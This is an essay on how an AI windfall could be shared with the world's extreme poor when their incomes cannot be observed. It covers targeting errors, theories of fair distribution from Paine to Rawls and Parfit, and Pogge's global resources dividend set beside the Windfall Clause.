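# Sharing an AI windfall with the world's poorest people when their incomes cannot be observed

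## The windfall, the worst-off and the missing income records

Advanced artificial intelligence could make a few firms or countries extraordinarily rich. Some proposals would share part of this windfall with the world's poorest people, most of whom live in countries with little stake in the AI industry. Researchers in AI governance have worked mainly on how firms could commit the money in advance. For decades, development economists have studied how to get cash to poor households when no government or charity knows what those households earn.

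### Transformative AI and windfall profits

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. This definition does not specify who gains. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list income distribution among nine large questions for economists, along with decision-making power and geoeconomics (roughly, how economic strength shifts between states).

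A windfall, in this literature, is a profit larger than any company has yet earned. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI firms bind themselves to give away part of such profits. They suggested an indicative threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP, the world's total yearly output), counting profit before income tax. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) give a figure of $107 trillion for world output in 2023 in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, so the threshold is about $1.07 trillion a year, or roughly $270 billion a quarter.

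O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why so much profit might go to so few firms. If machines replace workers, a larger share of a company's income goes to its owners rather than to wages, and relatively few people own much capital. Digital products also tend to be expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer, which favours large sellers. And if a system can apply what it learns in one field to another, a company with data and customers in many fields has an advantage over a specialist.

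They add that economists do not agree on any of this. AI skills might transfer badly between fields, which would produce separate monopolies in many industries rather than one global giant. Systems might also come to need less data, which would weaken the advantage of the companies that have the most. Price competition could also reduce profits and leave customers with part of the gain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

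Wealth from AI could also become concentrated in some countries. Taxes on a rich firm mostly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them, so poor countries might receive little. Poorer countries have often caught up by selling cheap labour to industrialise, and O’Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could close that route. Automation could also reduce demand for poor countries' exports, if workers in rich countries lose their jobs first.

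No AI company earns a windfall yet. Among firms whose profits come mainly from AI, the chip-maker NVIDIA is probably the closest. It reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Four such quarters would add up to $310 billion, a little under a third of the threshold. NVIDIA's operating income had more than doubled in a year, and two more years of growth at that pace would put it above the threshold, though that growth may not continue.

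The companies that build the models are much further from a windfall. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The losses are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's figure leaves out certain costs, and Anthropic made a profit on its own adjusted measure. Investors expect far more than either company earns now. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), they valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, and its seven founders held about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the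 offer price.

### Poverty lines, rates and gaps

The worst-off are the people with the lowest standard of living, which most work on cash transfers measures by consumption, the value of what a person eats, uses and pays for in a day. A poverty line is a cut-off on that measure. The poverty rate is the share of people below the line, and the poverty gap is the total amount by which they fall short of it.

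Take five people and a line of $3.00 a day:

| Person | Consumption per day | Below the line? | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1.00 | Yes | $2.00 |
| Bashir | $2.00 | Yes | $1.00 |
| Chipo | $2.80 | Yes | $0.20 |
| Dina | $4.00 | No | – |
| Emeka | $12.00 | No | – |

The poverty rate is 60%. The poverty gap is $3.20 a day, and a donor who knew all five incomes could end poverty in this group for exactly that amount.

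Lowering the rate and closing the gap can require giving money to different people. Giving Chipo twenty cents lowers the rate to 40%. Giving Ana, who is much poorer, a dollar and a half closes nearly half of the gap but doesn't change the rate, because she is still under the line. A planner who cares only about the rate will therefore give money to the people just below the line and give the poorest nothing. Economists have known for decades that this is true when the planner sees everyone's consumption, and Sahoo and colleagues show that it is also true when the planner has only partial information.

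Economists state international poverty lines in purchasing-power-parity (PPP) dollars, which correct for price differences between countries. One PPP dollar buys roughly as much in Malawi or India as one dollar bought in the United States in the base year. Food and rent cost less in most poor countries, so someone living on $3.00 a day in PPP terms usually has much less than $3.00 at the market exchange rate.

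The literature uses two extreme poverty lines, and figures based on one do not match figures based on the other. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line from $2.15 a day in 2017 PPP dollars to $3.00 in 2021 PPP dollars. The Bank uses the median of low-income countries' national poverty lines. Most of the increase came from changes in those national lines (World Bank, 2025), and only a small part came from price changes. The higher line and new survey data together raised the 2022 count of people in extreme poverty from 713 million to 838 million. The rate rose from 37.0% to 45.5% in Sub-Saharan Africa, but in South Asia, where India had supplied a new survey, it fell from 9.7% to 7.3% despite the higher line.

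About 811 million people, one in ten, live below the extreme poverty line of $3.00 a day in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The number was around 2.3 billion in 1990, but the poverty rate has not changed since 2019. More than half of the extremely poor live in nine economies. The group is more than four times as large under the $8.30 line that the Bank uses for upper-middle-income countries, with 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, living below it.

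These totals are less certain than they look. The 2026 figure is a "nowcast", a projection from older surveys and more recent economic data, and one new survey can change it by millions. When the World Bank added a survey from Pakistan in March 2026, its count of poor people in the surrounding region rose by 21 million. In another update, the Bank reported that new data for Western and Central Africa added 15.6 million. These increases reflected new information about people who were already poor, not a rise in poverty.

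### Why nobody has a list of the poor

Governments in rich countries know most people's incomes because employers and taxpayers report them. That works where large firms employ most of the workforce, but in poorer countries much work is informal, such as casual labour, small farms, market stalls and unregistered businesses. A farmer who eats part of the harvest and sells the rest for cash has no payslip. News Central, in *Nearly 300 Million Workers Live in Extreme Poverty*, reported an International Labour Organization estimate of about 2.1 billion informal workers in 2026.

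Tax records cannot supply the missing income data. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, report that 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru had incomes below the level at which income tax begins, so the tax office had no reason to ask what they earned. Its records would separate the top fifth or so from everyone else, but a scheme for the worst-off needs to distinguish destitute households from those in the middle of the income distribution, and the records could not do that.

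Household surveys measure consumption in detail and are the source of the World Bank's figures. But Sahoo and colleagues put their typical coverage at 0.001% to 0.01% of a country's population, or 500 to 5,000 people in a country of 50 million. Some surveys are far bigger (Hanna and Olken had records for 263,705 Indonesian households) but still leave out the great majority. Other places have no recent survey. In 2022, fewer than half of the people in Sub-Saharan Africa lived in countries with survey data from within about three years of that date.

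Sahoo and colleagues regard regular surveys of everybody as prohibitively expensive. A census that asked a research survey's questions in order to hand out money would also probably get worse answers than the survey did. People have no particular reason to lie to a research survey, since nothing depends on their answers. Once an answer decides who gets paid, a household gains by reporting less than it consumes, and officials cannot easily check what it ate last month. India does base some of its assistance on incomes that people report and nobody verifies, but Hanna and Olken describe this as an exception because of these problems.

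Most programmes therefore predict a household's consumption from things an official can see, such as what its roof is made of or whether it owns a refrigerator. Others ask neighbours who is poor, or pay everyone in a poor district. All of these methods misclassify some people.

### Exclusion and inclusion errors

Suppose officials cannot observe what the five people in the example consume, so they decide to pay $2.00 a day to anyone whose house has a thatched roof. Ana, Chipo and Dina qualify, but Bashir does not because his roof is an old sheet of tin.

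| | Scheme pays | Scheme does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor** | Correct: Ana, Chipo | Exclusion error: Bashir |
| **Not poor** | Inclusion error: Dina | Correct: Emeka |

The exclusion error is the share of poor people whom the scheme fails to pay, here one in three. The inclusion error is the share of non-poor people whom it pays, here one in two. Some writers instead define inclusion error as the share of recipients who are not poor, here one in three, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without its denominator.

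Officials can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If they relax the rule until it covers all five people, the scheme becomes a universal payment, which reaches everyone who is poor but also pays everyone who isn't. If they tighten the rule, they exclude Dina and perhaps Chipo.

The example also shows why missing information costs money even when a rule finds the right people. The scheme spends $6.00 a day to close $2.20 of the $3.20 gap. It lifts Ana exactly to the line, gives Chipo $1.80 more than needed to reach it, gives Dina money that does not reduce poverty, and leaves Bashir's shortfall unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues put the global poverty gap under the older $2.15 line at 0.08% of world output in 2023, or roughly $86 billion a year. That would be the full cost of ending extreme poverty only if a donor could see every household's shortfall and pay exactly that amount.

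### Three different failures of identification

When people say, as they often do, that aid agencies cannot "identify" the poor, they can mean any of three separate gaps in knowledge. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

Better identity documents do not show who is poor. An official may have a person's birth certificate, phone number and national identity card with fingerprints and still not know whether that person lives on two dollars a day or twelve. Better measures of consumption help identify the poor, and paying everyone removes the need to identify them.

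Not knowing whether a claimant is a distinct living person is a separate problem from not knowing their income. One man may register under four names, or a family may go on collecting a dead grandmother's payment. A universal payment removes the need to know anyone's income, but it still has to reach each person only once, which Hanna and Olken call the main challenge for a universal scheme. Proof of identity can also be missing when poverty is known, as when a whole village knows that a widow is destitute but she has no document to prove who she is.

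International donors usually know only that poor people are common in a place, and surveys are good enough to show this. The World Bank estimates that low-income countries held about 9% of the world's population in 2023 and 44% of its extremely poor people. With a global extreme poverty rate of about 10%, this implies that roughly half of the people in low-income countries are extremely poor. A donor who paid every resident of those countries would therefore send about half of the money to people above the poverty line. The inclusion error, or the share of the world's non-poor people who are paid, would be only about 5%, since nearly all of them live elsewhere. The exclusion error, or the share of extremely poor people who are missed, would be 56%. These people live in richer countries, where poverty is less common and location is less help in finding them.

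## What each principle of fair distribution needs to know about people

How much a donor loses by not knowing who is poor depends on the donor's goal. Philosophers have defended several principles for dividing wealth, mostly assuming that the facts about people are known. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, makes this assumption explicit by asking his audience to imagine that they know how well off everyone would be under each option before judging which option is better.

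### Equal shares in a common inheritance

An equal share for everyone requires the fewest facts about recipients. In *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet written in the winter of 1795–96, Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. He accepted that farmers own the value they add to land by cultivating it. But he argued that landowners owe the community a ground-rent because private ownership also shut most people out of the land itself. He proposed to collect it mainly by taking a tenth of property when its owner died. Everyone would receive fifteen pounds at age 21 and ten pounds a year from age 50.

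Paine wanted the rich to receive the money too, because paying everybody avoids "invidious distinctions" and because the payment replaces an inheritance that belongs to each person by right, whatever else that person owns. People who did not want the money could leave it in the fund, and Paine assumed in his costing that a tenth of 21-year-olds would. An official running the scheme would need to know a claimant's age and whether the claimant had already collected, but not the claimant's income. Paine did, however, set aside the surplus for blind and disabled people under 50, who would have had to show that they qualified.

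Two modern philosophers have extended the idea. Hillel Steiner holds that everyone in the world has an equal claim to the value of its natural resources, so people who hold more than their share owe the difference to a global fund. Philippe Van Parijs also treats gifts, bequests and even good jobs as partly a matter of luck, and would tax them to pay the highest basic income an economy can sustain. To set that level, a government has to know how people in general respond to taxes, but not whether any particular recipient is poor.

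It is less clear that AI profits should go into a common fund. Some of them come from land, minerals and energy, and Paine's argument about land would cover that part. The rest looks more like what he called acquired property, where he thought equality was impossible because people contribute unequally. He still argued for taxing this kind of wealth, because nobody could grow rich alone on an island. Whatever people accumulate beyond what their own hands produce comes from living in society, he argued, so they owe part of it back. This applies to profits from a model trained on other people's writing at least as well as it does to an eighteenth-century merchant's fortune. But the argument doesn't establish how much they owe or that society must divide it equally.

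### Enough, priority and the lowest group

The other well-known principles direct money towards people who are badly off, and they differ in how much a fund must know to follow them.

Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that inequality among people who all have enough does not matter in itself. A fund that followed this "sufficiency" view would raise people to a threshold and then stop. It would need to know who is below the threshold and, to set the payments, how far below it they are.

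Harry Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency defines "enough" as a reasonable contentment that may differ from person to person, depending on their aims and circumstances, according to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), a critique of his arguments. Two people who both live on $4 a day could then fall on different sides of the threshold, so a fund would have to know their ambitions as well as their consumption. A single poverty line for everyone is cruder, but officials can use it. Roger Crisp's version of sufficiency places the threshold at the point where an impartial observer would stop feeling compassion. Below it, benefits count for more the worse off the recipient is, so a fund following Crisp would need to know how well off everyone below the threshold is, but nothing about people above it.

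Under Parfit's own proposal, the Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, with no threshold. A destitute person's claim depends on how badly off that person is, not on how rich anyone else is. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

If person *i* is at level *u<sub>i</sub>*, a prioritarian tries to maximise the sum of *f(u<sub>i</sub>)* over all people, where *f* rises with *u<sub>i</sub>* but by less and less. To apply this, a fund needs to know everyone's level, at least roughly. It also has to choose *f*, because Parfit leaves to judgement how much extra weight worse-off people should get, and decide what the levels measure. Parfit measures benefits, such as better health or a longer life, and a dollar usually buys more of these for a poor person than for a rich one. He also separates people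 who are badly off now from people whose lives as a whole go badly. A survey of last week's meals provides some information about the first group, but a fund would need to know about people's whole lives to identify the second.

Under the difference principle in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the better prospects of people at the top are just only if they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. Rawls measures prospects by an index of "primary goods", the things that people want whatever else they want, including rights, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth. Since everyone in a just society has the same basic rights, the index mostly has to compare people by income, wealth and authority. Rawls treats the least advantaged as a group rather than a particular person, and suggests defining the group by a typical position, such as that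 of an unskilled worker, or as everyone with less than half the median income and wealth.

A pair of outcomes from Parfit's lecture shows how these views come apart:

| | Person A | Person B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Outcome 2 | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, chooses Outcome 2. Someone who applies Rawls's test to these two people chooses Outcome 1, because B is worse off than A in both outcomes and does better in that one. Moving from Outcome 1 to Outcome 2 gives A five units and takes one from B, so a prioritarian prefers Outcome 1 only if B's one unit counts for more than A's five. For a defender of sufficiency, the choice depends on the threshold. If it is 10, Outcome 1 is better because B has enough only there, but if it is 8, both people have enough in either outcome.

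The difference principle requires less measurement than the Priority View, because it does not matter how far one person is above another. Rawls notes that precise comparisons of benefits between people are unnecessary: "It suffices that the least favored person can be identified". A windfall fund cannot identify this person, but it might identify the worst-off group. For example, a survey can show that landless labourers in some district are worse off than anyone else without naming any of them.

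The fund would also have to know how that group would fare under each scheme it might adopt, which is a question about economics and politics more than about individuals. Using the principle this way would stretch it, because Rawls wrote it to judge a society's laws and main institutions, which he distinguished from the allocation of particular goods to known people.

### Compensation for lost work and used knowledge

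Some people might have a claim on an AI windfall because of what they did or what happened to them, whether or not they are poor. A translator may have lost clients to a machine, and a programmer may have written code that a company used to train its model. According to Parfit, the philosopher Robert Nozick rejected judging distributions by how well off people are, and held that justice depends on how each person came to have what they have.

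A compensation fund would therefore need a causal history for each claimant. It would have to estimate what the translator would have earned without AI, separating AI's effect on her income from that of a recession or a new competitor. It might also owe something to young people in poor countries where automation has closed off the usual route through factory work, but no one could tell which of them would have got the factory jobs. The programmer's claim is even harder to assess because, although the model could not exist if all the code were removed from its training data, removing one person's code would probably make no detectable difference.

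Compensation also selects different people. A translator in Geneva could have a much larger claim than a farmer in Malawi who has never used a computer and whose life AI has not affected. A fund meant to reach the world's poorest people would need a reason to pay the translator. Arguments for sharing wealth can still appeal to history without individual records. *A Global Resources Dividend* (Pogge 1999) argues for sharing resource wealth partly on the grounds that conquest and slavery helped to produce present inequality.

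### Bostrom's common good principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" specifically for advanced AI. O'Keefe, speaking about the Windfall Clause in 2019, summarised it as the premise that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also wrote that AI should serve widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that a firm might share profits above some very high ceiling with all of humanity, either evenly or according to other universal moral criteria.

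Because of that "or", an equal payment to everyone and a fund for the destitute could both satisfy the principle. But O'Keefe takes it to require a more even distribution than national taxes would produce, so a fund could not turn someone away because of the country they live in. O'Keefe's project deliberately left the deeper questions of political philosophy to others, and until someone answers them, a fund cannot tell what it needs to know about its recipients.

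The Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines for AI research, contain a similar statement with a different emphasis: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible" (quoted in Conn 2018, *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*). A fund could follow this principle by paying a hundred million city-dwellers who already have bank accounts instead of fifty million villagers who are poorer and harder to reach. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn he worried about this style of reasoning, because adding up benefits can justify harming a small group for the sake of a larger one. Bostrom's reference to *all* of humanity makes it harder to justify leaving out the villagers.

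The table sets the principles side by side.

| Principle | What a fund would do | What it must know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Divide the money by the number of people | How many there are, and that each collects only once |
| Sufficiency | Raise people to a threshold, then stop | Who is below the threshold, and how far |
| Priority View | Give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is | Everyone's level, at least roughly |
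| Difference principle | Choose the scheme that leaves the lowest group best off | Which group is lowest, and how it would fare under each scheme |
| Compensation | Repay losses and contributions | What each person lost or supplied, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Common good principle | Benefit all of humanity | Nothing definite until someone chooses how to share the benefits |

A $100 billion fund would come to about $12 each if shared among everyone alive, or about $123 each if shared only among the 811 million people below the World Bank's poverty line of $3.00 a day.

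### Whether to change the principle or only the rule

A principle of fair distribution defines which results are better, and a payment rule is a way to get good results with the information available. A fund that cannot observe incomes usually confuses the two if it adopts equal shares as its principle just because it can carry them out.

We can tell which of the two principles a fund follows by asking what it would do with an accurate list of what everyone consumes. Paine would still pay rich and poor the same, because he thought the money was owed to all of them. A prioritarian who had been paying everyone equally would stop and send most of the money to the poorest. So only the prioritarian has a reason to spend something on better information now.

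The principles also lead to different rules when a fund knows nothing about individuals. Suppose Ana is at level 1 and her neighbour is at level 3, and the fund has two units of benefit to give but can't tell which person is which. In this example, one more unit for a person at level *n* has a moral weight of 6/*n*, which is 6 at level 1, 3 at level 2, 2 at level 3 and 1.5 at level 4. The fund can give each person one unit or give both units to one of them at random.

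| | One unit each | Both units to one person at random |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted benefit, on average | 8 | 6.25 |
| Level of the worse-off person afterwards | 2 | 3 or 1, equally likely |
| People below a threshold of 3 afterwards | 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

The prioritarian splits the money. Someone who cares only about the worst-off person expects the same result on average either way, and would split it to be safe. A defender of sufficiency who only counts the people below the threshold would gamble, because one unit is too little to lift Ana over it and two are just enough. A fund that dropped its principle because it lacked information would have no basis for choosing between splitting and gambling.

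A fund with only partial information can also overlook people who are badly off. Suppose it has ten claimants and knows that exactly one is destitute, but not which one. Each has a 90% chance of being all right, so nobody seems badly off if the fund looks only at each person's average prospects, even though one of them certainly is. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue, in effect, that someone who knows what they would choose with full information should choose the same without it. On this view, the fund should give the destitute person's claim its full weight, and not knowing who that person is affects only how the fund tries to reach them.

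Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, cites their argument while replying to two critics of his theory, Voorhoeve and Michael Otsuka. The critics had objected that the Priority View goes wrong when only one person's interests are at stake. This objection seems less of a problem for a fund, which is always choosing between people.

There are better reasons to think that ignorance should affect the principle itself. Raymond Geuss, quoted in Leiter Reports (2007), complained that it is extremely difficult to tell whether a society meets Rawls's difference principle, and thought this helped to explain why Rawls's theory has had almost no political effect. The worry has some force for a windfall fund. A company that promised to do its best for the lowest group could claim success whatever happened, while anyone can check a promise to pay forty dollars to every adult in a named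 district. This is a strong argument for putting the second promise in the contract, but a weaker one for changing the principle of fairness, since the trustees might choose that district because its residents are among the poorest people in the world.

Rawls let practical limits influence his choice of principle. He thought equality of opportunity was not enough on its own, partly because families make it impossible to give equally talented children equal chances, and he wrote that "we may want to adopt a principle which recognizes this fact". But he also had a moral reason, that nobody deserves their talents. And the obstacle he had in mind will last as long as there are families, whereas surveys and better data can reduce ignorance about incomes.

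A fund could also narrow its aims without adopting a different view of fairness. *Why not More Equality?* argues that people who are undecided about inequalities among those who have enough may have a pragmatic reason to concentrate on those who don't. And if a fund has no information that distinguishes one claimant from another, there is another reason to pay them equally. Parfit points out that when officials divide publicly owned goods unequally, others may rightly suspect favouritism, so it makes sense to start from equal shares and ask for a reason to depart from them.

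Lack of information is a bigger problem for compensation than for any other principle. A household consumes a definite amount even if no official knows it, but there may be no fact about how much of an AI company's profit comes from one essay among billions of training documents. Paine faced a similar problem when he argued that employers often grow rich by paying too little for labour. He doubted that anyone could calculate exactly how much each worker had contributed to the profits, so he proposed a common fund instead. AI companies could likewise treat human knowledge as a shared inheritance instead of tracing each contribution. They would have good reason to do so, though it would replace compensation with something closer to equal shares.

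### Whether the principles hold between countries

Paine thought his principle was general, but he designed a national fund. Rawls restricted the difference principle to a single society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), Rawls expected in his first book that fair rules between states would look much like existing international law, with no requirement to reduce inequality between rich and poor countries.

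Critics found it inconsistent of Rawls to apply the difference principle only within a society. He objected to institutions that let birth into a rich family determine a person's prospects, and birth in a rich country is just as much a matter of luck. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that the principle should cover the whole world. Rawls had applied it to the "basic structure", the main institutions that share out the gains from cooperation, and they argued that the institutions of world trade do this across borders. Rawls imagines people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society, and Beitz concluded that it should hide their nationality too. People who did not know whether they would be born in Norway or Niger would want to raise the lowest position in the world.

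Beitz had another argument that would hold even if countries did not trade. Some countries have oil or gold by luck. Talent is also a matter of luck, but unlike a mineral deposit, it is part of who a person is. He thought that countries choosing fairly would therefore agree to share resource wealth, so that each had a chance to meet its people's basic needs. The argument from trade is probably more useful for AI profits, since only part of their value comes from natural resources.

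Brian Barry doubted that trade creates obligations of this kind. He pointed out that people traded pots and weapons across prehistoric Europe, yet nobody thinks of them as members of a single cooperative enterprise. On his view, paying for a chatbot would not by itself entitle a person in Lagos to a share of the company's profits.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls rejected the global version of his principle. He gave rich countries a duty to help "burdened societies", which are too poor or too badly governed to maintain decent institutions, but this duty ends once those institutions work. He believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, and that countries make their own decisions about saving, education and population. On this view, it would be disrespectful to make one country pay for another's choices. Kok-Chor Tan and others have objected to Rawls's willingness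 to respect some undemocratic governments, under which people could end up poor because of policies they had no say in.

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of global justice*, argues that a state owes its citizens a justification for inequality because it forces them to obey laws that it makes in their name. Since there is no world state, he concludes that there are no duties of economic justice across borders. But he accepts a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme suffering wherever it occurs.

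Several philosophers have replied that international institutions coerce people too. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel point to the World Trade Organization, which a poor country cannot realistically leave. Arash Abizadeh points to borders, since states use force against the foreigners they keep out. Miriam Ronzoni asks instead whether states ought to create shared institutions because of how they use power over one another. Laura Valentini thinks that different kinds of coercion call for different principles, and that neither side has described the right ones for the world as a whole. Their opponents can accept that border guards and tax offices both use force and still deny that they owe people the same thing. The critics have shown that Nagel's distinction between the state and international institutions is less clear than it looked, but they have not shown that a full difference principle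 applies beyond the state.

Much of this argument concerns principles that depend on shared institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if the lost city of Atlantis turned up tomorrow, both camps would deny that distributive justice is owed to its people, because they have never shared an institution with the rest of the world. The Priority View has no such condition. Parfit says it applies to everyone, even people in communities that have never heard of one another, because each person's claim depends only on their own level of well-being. A prioritarian fund could therefore pay a farmer who has no connection to the AI economy without first settling whether world trade is like a state.

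A fund that accepted Nagel's view could still send money to people in extreme poverty, but it would do so for humanitarian reasons and could stop once the worst suffering ended. A fund that followed Rawls would check whether a country's courts and ministries work before it checked what households eat, and it might send advisers instead of cash. Under a global difference principle, payments would continue above the poverty line as long as they improved the position of the worst-off group.

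## Committing the money: the global resources dividend and the Windfall Clause

Companies and governments have to promise to share a windfall before they have it, because once they hold a fortune they have more to lose by sharing it and more power to refuse. Thomas Pogge's global resources dividend (GRD) would make governments pay a charge on natural resources under international law. The Windfall Clause would have AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinary profit. Pogge was writing about oil and hunger in the 1990s, but he argues that rich people already owe the money, an argument the Windfall Clause lacks.

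### How the global resources dividend would work

Under the GRD, a government would keep control of its oil, minerals and land, but would have to pay a small part of the value of whatever it used or sold. Saudi Arabia, for example, would owe a charge on every barrel of oil it pumped, whether for use at home or for export, but nothing on oil it left in the ground. Pogge compares this to preferred stock. The world's poor would hold a stake in all limited resources, and nobody could take that stake away. It would give them a right to income from the resources but no vote on how a country uses them. The charge could also cover farmland, and air and water into which people release pollution.

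Pogge suggested starting the dividend at up to 1% of world output, so that undoing centuries of accumulated poverty would not take too long, and expected a lower rate to be enough later. In the late 1990s, 1% was about $300 billion a year, or $250 per person in the poorest fifth of humanity. The same share of 2023 output, about $1.07 trillion, would equal the Windfall Clause's threshold for a single company's annual profit.

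A charge of $2 a barrel on oil, for example, would have raised $50 billion a year from the 68.6 million barrels then produced each day. That was a sixth of the target, and it would have added about five cents to a gallon of petrol. The oil-owning governments would pay the charge and pass on what they could through higher prices, so importers such as Japan would bear some of it. Pogge wanted the other resources to be easy to measure, and scarce or polluting enough that people ought to use less of them. He would exempt drinking water and land used to grow staple foods.

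Other countries would enforce the charge through trade. If an agency reported that a country had not paid, all the others would have to put duties on that country's exports until the duties had raised the missing sum and the cost of collecting it. Most countries' imports and exports are each worth between a tenth and a half of their national income, so few would give up trade to avoid a charge of about 1%. Pogge concedes that this works only if both the United States and the European Union take part. He takes some hope from nineteenth-century Britain, which suppressed the Atlantic slave trade at its own expense after a largely moral campaign by its citizens. No government has adopted the dividend.

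The money would go to raising the world's minimum standard of living, which for Pogge includes literacy, legal protection and freedom from bondage as well as food and medicine. Governments that used it well would receive it directly. Where a government did not, the scheme could give cash to poor people or pay UN agencies and charities, and if none of these worked, the money would go to other countries.

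Pogge would base each country's share on its population, its average income and how effectively it had reduced poverty. He would leave out the number of poor people, because a government that received more money for having more poor people could gain by keeping them poor. Nobody needs to survey households to measure population or average income. But judging effectiveness does require measuring poverty, and a government that gains from a falling poverty rate has a motive to interfere with the survey.

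### Three reasons why the rich might owe it

Many people regard helping strangers as optional, or think they have done their part by giving to their church or old university. They take a duty not to harm others more seriously. Pogge therefore tries to show that the rich take part in an injustice. He offers three grounds for this, drawn from competing philosophical traditions, so that someone who accepts only one can still support the dividend.

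One of Pogge's arguments for the dividend is that rich and poor live under shared institutions. Trade, loans and diplomacy connect them so closely that demand in rich countries can determine whether a landowner grows coffee for export or food for local people. Pogge argues that if another workable set of global rules would greatly reduce severe poverty, the people who impose the present rules are responsible for the difference. Bad rulers and harsh climates may explain which countries are poor, but he denies that they explain how much poverty there is in the world. He compares this to suicide, where explaining each case does not explain the overall rate.

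Another is that the rich exclude the poor from natural resources without compensating them. John Locke held that people may take things from nature if they leave "enough, and as good" for others, and that everyone could agree to relax this limit if doing so would make them all better off. Pogge answers that many of the poorest are about as badly off as living people can be, so they cannot have gained from relaxing it. The money rich consumers pay for the oil they burn goes to other rich people, such as ruling families.

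The last ground is that today's starting positions came out of a violent history of conquest, slavery and genocide. Pogge argues that nobody should tolerate such extreme inequality when the process behind it broke all the important moral rules on a massive scale. He does not ask for reparations or blame anyone for what their ancestors did. Some people reply that Africa would be just as poor if Europeans had never colonised it. Pogge answers that different individuals would then have been born, so no one can tell a starving person alive today that they would have starved anyway. This argument is risky because it makes it equally hard to say that colonialism left that person worse off, but the risk matters less for Pogge because he is not claiming damages for anyone.

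### Objections from Heath and Hayward

Joseph Heath denies that countries owe each other distributive justice. In *Rawls on Global Distributive Justice* (2005), he defends Rawls's refusal to apply the difference principle between nations. Pogge can accept this and still defend the dividend, because he claims only that the rich should stop imposing rules that harm the poor. The remaining question is whether the rules do harm the poor, compared with an alternative that nobody has tried. Pogge sketches that alternative but does not estimate its effects in any detail.

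Heath also argued that the dividend could hurt poor countries with few resources of their own. Hayward (2005), in *Thomas Pogge's Global Resources Dividend*, traces this problem to Pogge's conception of natural resources. According to a reader's summary (2021), Hayward thinks a charge on extraction falls on poor countries that extract resources but not on rich countries that turn them into valuable products. If the extractors pass the charge on, manufactured goods become more expensive and poor countries pay again. He also doubts that such a small charge would help the environment much.

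Pogge replies that the poor consume few resources and would receive all of the money, and the amounts support him. A poor country with ten million people that pumped 100,000 barrels a day would owe $73 million a year at $2 a barrel. If all its people were among the poorest fifth of humanity and received Pogge's average of $250 each, they would receive $2.5 billion in total.

The reply fails for people the money does not reach. Pogge would withhold funds from a country where nobody could spend them effectively, but its people would still face higher prices. They would be worse off than without the dividend, and some would probably be among the world's poorest.

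Hayward proposes to charge countries for their "ecological space", roughly how much nature each uses up or pollutes per person. This would put more of the burden on rich importers, although Pogge's version also covers some pollution, so the two are closer than they first appear. In *Allowing the poor to share the earth*, Pogge continues to defend the dividend as a compromise, a modest step that people with different views could accept. He contrasts it with Hillel Steiner's global fund, which Steiner presents as a fully just way to govern the planet's resources.

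### Whether these grounds extend to AI

The argument from natural resources seems the hardest to extend to AI. Haubrich, in *Global Poverty and the Moral Obligations of Businesses*, compares the things philosophers have wanted to equalise, including welfare and opportunity, and concludes that natural resources are the least objectionable choice. Chris Armstrong's *Natural Resources* challenges the common inference that everyone has an equal claim to oil because nobody made it. Even someone who accepts that inference would have trouble applying it to an AI model, which engineers built and investors paid for.

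The global resources dividend would leave nearly all of an AI windfall uncharged, because Pogge's charge depends on how much of a natural resource someone uses rather than on what they earn by using it. The dividend would already cover the gas that powers a data centre and the copper inside it. But a data centre and an aluminium smelter that burned the same amount of gas would owe the same for it, even if the data centre made a hundred times as much profit.

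Paine's reasoning might treat training data as a shared inheritance, but this does not help Pogge's argument. Training a model on a text leaves the text available to other people, unlike taking a barrel of oil, which nobody else can then burn. Pogge's argument would fit better if a few firms controlled scarce chips and electricity and kept everyone else from using them.

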